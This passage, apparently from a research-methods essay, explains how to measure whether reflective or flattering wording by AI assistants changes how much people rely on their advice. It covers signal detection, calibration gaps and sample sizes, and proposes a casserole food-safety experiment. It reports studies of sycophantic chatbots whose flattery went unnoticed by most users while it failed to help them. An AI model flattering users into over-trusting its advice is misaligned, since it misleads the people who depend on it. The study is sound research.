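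Campagner (2026) lists a version that ignores minus signs, which seems a mistake for this purpose. If the homeowner disliked the assistant so much that she lowered her estimate to $8,000, her weight would be −0.5, but the unsigned version would record 0.5, as if she had moved halfway toward the advice. A condescending reflection might well move some people away from the advice in this way.

Neither version measures whether the advice was good. A weight of 0.9 is sensible if the assistant has seen a thousand local roofing bills, but reckless if it made up its estimate.

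### Accepting more or judging better

With yes-or-no questions, researchers can count how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes these two rates with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people tell right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice in general. In this theory, accepting right advice is a "hit" and accepting wrong advice is a "false alarm".

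The method converts each rate into a *z* score, which is its position on a bell curve measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% has a *z* of 0, and 80% has a *z* of 0.84. Two formulas then give the results:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A higher d′ (pronounced "d prime") means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong. A lower criterion means that they accept advice of any kind more readily. In this invented example, a reflective opening makes people accept more advice:

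| | Plain reply | Reflective reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accept right advice | 80% | 88% |
| Accept wrong advice | 50% | 65% |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Criterion | −0.42 | −0.78 |
| Final accuracy if 70% of the advice is right | 71% | 72% |
| Final accuracy if 50% of the advice is right | 65% | 61.5% |

After the reflective reply, people accept more right advice and more wrong advice, and they are no better at telling the two apart. There are only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right one. After plain replies, people accept 80% of right advice and reject 50% of wrong advice, so if 70% of the advice is right, their final accuracy is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%. The reflective opening raises final accuracy slightly if the assistant is right more than about 65% of the time, and lowers it otherwise.

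A company that tested the opening sentence with its best model and looked only at accuracy would see a rise from 71% to 72% and think the sentence harmless. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that similar accuracy can conceal a change in how much evidence people demand. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar problem in a real experiment. Explaining the AI's advice in ordinary language raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations also made people follow the advice more, and this effect did not differ between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

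Accepting more advice can help, because people often start out too reluctant. Berger and colleagues pooled ten sets of decisions on topics such as skin cancer, faked videos and hotel reviews. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The formulas give a d′ of about 0.43 and a criterion of about +0.63, so these people were poor judges of the advice and inclined to reject it. In the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%. People would have done better to accept more of its advice, even for a bad reason such as a pleasant opening sentence. However, the AI in these studies gave only a verdict or a probability and didn't converse, and the people who chatted with Jones and colleagues' model were far easier to persuade.

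How readily someone should accept advice also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. The same willingness to believe could be fine for a film recommendation and dangerous for an insulin dose, so an experiment that uses only trivia can't show whether reflective wording makes people careless about serious matters.

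If a participant sees five pieces of wrong advice and rejects them all, their false alarm rate is 0, and the formula can't be used because the *z* score for 0 is minus infinity. The same paper avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of pieces of wrong advice, which makes the rate 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 8%.

### Starting from the user's own answer

People sometimes accept advice because they already had the same answer. In that case the advice didn't change anything, and a count of acceptances will exaggerate the assistant's influence. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking for an answer before the advice and again after it, and counting only the cases in which the two could conflict. They calculate two rates:

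- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people who were wrong switched to right advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people who were right kept their answer against wrong advice.

The researchers tested the measures on 200 people judging whether hotel reviews were fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, and the researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

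| | Advice only | Advice with key words marked |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People who received only advice switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they seem to have mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI said. Schemmer and colleagues took the remaining 71.9%, who kept a right answer against wrong advice, as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but the similar switching rates suggest otherwise. With the key words marked, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad. The two rates have to be read together, because someone who stubbornly keeps every first answer will score high on self-reliance without judging the advice.

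Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's has become standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, and 20 of them did this. The method is slightly artificial, because many people ask an assistant before they have made up their minds, and someone who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it. In one experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who answered first were about as accurate as people who saw the AI's prediction immediately. This is mildly reassuring, but people have less pride at stake when they predict a stranger's behavior than when they judge their own quarrel.

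Sometimes even a perfect judge couldn't tell from the available clues that an assistant was wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it as well as possible. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree.

Suppose a user disagrees with an assistant on 100 two-option questions. On 50 of them, the assistant reports well-documented facts and is right 90% of the time. On the other 50, it guesses about the user's own town and is right 30% of the time. An ideal user would follow it on the facts and ignore it on the town, and would expect to get 45 + 35 = 80 right. A user who always followed it would expect to get 60 right. The real user follows it on 40 of the factual questions and 30 of the local ones, and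 would also expect to get 60 right.

She is 20 answers short of the ideal because she followed the assistant too often and on the wrong questions. She followed it 70 times, when the ideal was 50. If she had chosen those 70 as well as possible, following it on all the factual questions and only 20 of the local ones, she would have got 72 right, 8 short of the ideal. Guo and colleagues call those 8 lost answers reliance loss. They call the other 12, which she lost by following the assistant on the wrong questions, discrimination loss.

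Separating these two losses could help explain what reflections do. A warm opening that only makes the user follow the assistant's advice more often would probably increase her reliance loss. A paraphrase that shows her the assistant has confused her town with another of the same name would reduce her discrimination loss. An average across both kinds of reflection could show no effect because the harm and the benefit cancelled out.

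Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment that used questions from a law school admission test. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI. People did rely on it too much, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Choosing the wrong questions on which to follow the AI hurt it far more, so simply making people more suspicious would have done little good.

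The method is harder to apply to conversations. To calculate what an ideal user would achieve, researchers have to know how often the assistant is right given each set of clues, but hardly any two conversations are alike. If every conversation is unique, researchers can mistakenly treat the ideal user as already knowing the answers. Guo and colleagues group similar cases to get a more cautious estimate, but grouping whole conversations would require many debatable choices.

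### The calibration gap

Researchers can also compare people's confidence in an assistant's answers with the assistant's own confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 Americans answers from three language models, with explanations. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers had also obtained each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, which users normally don't see.

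To measure calibration, they sorted the estimates into bands, compared average confidence with accuracy in each band, and averaged the differences, weighting each band by its number of answers. Suppose people are 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in another 40, of which 45% are right. The error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 points. The calibration gap is the difference between people's error and the model's. People's error was much larger than the model's for all three models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people were overconfident.

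They also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people's estimates about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' ordinary explanations evidently left out much of what could be known about their reliability.

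Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A person who had learned from daily use that chatbots are usually right would look overconfident on such a set, even if they had not misread any explanation.

The most useful result for research on reflection is that long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, with scores of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. Reflections also make replies longer, so if an experiment compares a reply with a reflection to the same reply without one, users may become more confident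 in the first simply because it is longer.

In Yazan and colleagues' study of their flood-barrier assistant, praise and analogies each seemed to make the assistant less persuasive when used alone, but neither effect was significant after they controlled for the length and readability of its answers.

Wording can also improve calibration. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the explanation's tone matched the model's real confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer, both gaps narrowed. But people's own answers didn't become more accurate, perhaps because knowing an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who has no better one.

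### What people say and what they do

Most studies of reflective wording have relied on ratings, which can miss a change in behavior or suggest one that didn't happen. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, marking the key words changed what people did but not their ratings of trust. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a large difference in ratings but none in behavior.

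One study entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some participants discussed the question with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Those who talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser nearly one standard deviation more trustworthy than those who talked to a person (*d* = 0.92). But average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and none of the differences was significant.

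This doesn't show that trust has no effect on behavior. When the advisers suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' £35.90, so people would have given about the same even if they had followed the more trusted adviser more closely. To test whether trust affects behavior, researchers need advisers who recommend different things.

Ratings can also miss harm. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and Kazemitabaar (2025) had novices work on a complex problem with either a highly sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic one. Only the less sycophantic chatbot significantly improved their work. Users rated the two equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% didn't notice the sycophancy.

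People may notice that an assistant is unreliable without acting on it. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated how often the model had been wrong. The model that had always been right averaged 3.0 out of 7 and the one that had always been wrong averaged 4.0, a significant difference. Students still followed the two models equally often on the final question.

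Self-reports are somewhat useful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more did follow its advice more, with a correlation of 0.43. That accounts for about 18% of the variation in behavior, which is too little for a questionnaire to replace measuring what people decide. Yu and Rau's sycophancy scale has the same limitation.

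Researchers can measure confidence only through self-report, but they can pay people to report it honestly. Suppose a participant states the probability that an answer is right and earns $1 minus the square of her error, which is the gap between that probability and the truth (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If she believes the chance is 70% and says so, she can expect to earn 79 cents. If she says 90% to be polite to the assistant, she can expect 75 cents. The difference is small, but her expected payment is highest when she states what she believes.

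### An experiment that isolates the wording

An experiment on this should change one kind of wording at a time. Suppose a user writes that her husband left a chicken casserole on the counter all night, that he never listens to her, and that she wants to know if they can still eat it once she has boiled it. The assistant's reply consists of one of these openings, followed by its advice:

| Group | Opening sentence |
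|---|---|
| Plain | None |
| Length control | "A casserole is a dish of meat or vegetables that people bake slowly in the oven." |
| Paraphrase | "Your casserole sat out all night, and you want to know whether boiling makes it safe." |
| Validation | "Anyone who had cooked a whole meal would be annoyed to find it on the counter." |
| Endorsement | "You're right about your husband, and he plainly doesn't listen when you ask him for things." |

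Each opening has 16 words. The right advice is to throw the casserole out, because some bacteria leave toxins that survive boiling. The wrong advice is to boil it for ten minutes and eat it. The endorsement is about the husband, so it can come before either piece of advice. If the assistant endorsed her idea that boiling would help, it would contradict the right advice, and the researchers could no longer hold the advice fixed.

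The drawback of the length control is that defining a casserole for someone who has just cooked one makes the assistant sound stupid. If people are more confident after the paraphrase than after the definition, the reason may be that the definition put them off. The plain group is there to check this. A sixth group should receive no reply and answer again, because people who are unsure often change their minds when asked twice. Jones and colleagues allowed for this with a formula that assumes a person who is 20% confident will switch 40% of the time by chance, but measuring how often people switch is safer.

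Some of the wrong advice in the experiment should come from misreading the question. Suppose the assistant wrongly thinks the user's casserole spent the night in the fridge and tells her to heat it up and eat it. Without a paraphrase, she could easily miss the mistake. If the reply begins "Your casserole was in the fridge all night", she will probably catch it, and her confidence in the advice should fall. An experiment that tested only accurate paraphrases would leave out the main way paraphrasing protects people.

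Participants would give their answer and their confidence in it both before and after the assistant's reply. Afterward, they would also estimate the probability that the assistant was right. They would have money at stake. For example, they could earn a dollar for a correct final answer and pay ten cents of it to consult a food-safety guide first. Declining to consult the guide would count as relying on the assistant.

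Researchers should also confirm that each opening does only what they intended. Coders who don't know the hypotheses or the results can label every opening as paraphrase, validation, endorsement or none of these. Maier and colleagues had a language model label their study's conversations and a research assistant independently label a tenth of them. They dropped five labels for which agreement scored below 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several human coders would be better than one for distinguishing validation from endorsement, since even experts on sycophancy often disagree.

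Fixed replies allow a clean comparison, but a single prewritten sentence may not make anyone feel heard. A live conversation would be more realistic, and Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is a good template, except that its two chatbots differed in their arguments as well as their phrasing. As a possible compromise, one model could write the advice with no information about the participant's group, and a second could add the opening without changing the rest. Researchers would still need to check conversation lengths, since ChatGPT averaged 525 words in Maier and colleagues' study and human advisers averaged 64.5.

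A follow-up a week or two later would show whether any added confidence lasts. Participants would answer the same questions without the assistant and say where they had learned each answer. They might remember the advice but forget the kind opening, or remember only that the assistant was nice. The researchers couldn't ethically let people believe for a week that boiling makes a spoiled casserole safe, so the follow-up would cover only low-stakes beliefs. It should use harmless errors, such as a wrong date for a battle, and correct them at the end.

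### How many people it needs

Small effects require large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment with two equal groups needs about 15.7 × (SD ÷ effect)² people in each, where SD is the standard deviation of the confidence ratings. An SD of 25 points is a reasonable assumption, since students' confidence in their answers had an SD of 25.7 points when Jones and colleagues tried out their questions.

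| Effect on confidence | People per group | Six groups |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | About 200 | About 1,200 |
| 3 points | About 1,090 | About 6,540 |

The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average. A study of that size could reliably detect an effect of about 8 points if it had two groups, but with six groups the effect would have to be about 14 points, which is a lot to expect from one sentence.

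These are minimum figures. Comparing paraphrase, validation and endorsement with the length control gives three chances of a false positive, and the simplest correction raises the 200 to about 270. If 30% of participants don't return for the follow-up, the researchers need to start with 286 to finish with 200. Testing whether an opening raises confidence more for wrong advice than for right advice takes about four times as many people in total, if each person sees only one kind of advice.

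A study needs fewer participants if each person rates several replies. If each person rates ten, and any two of her ratings correlate at 0.3, about 74 people per group are enough to detect a 7-point effect. But by the tenth reply that begins by repeating her question, she may have guessed what the study is about or grown tired of the repetition. The average effect over ten replies could then be smaller than the effect of the first. Regular users of assistants have seen far more than ten such replies, so the smaller effect may be more realistic.

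If the experiment finds no significant effect, the wording may be harmless or the study may have been too small. An equivalence test can help by checking whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit chosen in advance. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* used this test to compare an ordinary chatbot, which raised people's confidence in a guess by 5.4 points, with one told to confirm the guess, which raised it by 9.5. The two met the test for equivalence, but the limit was 11.3 points. With a limit that wide, a 7-point effect of reflective wording could also count as no effect.
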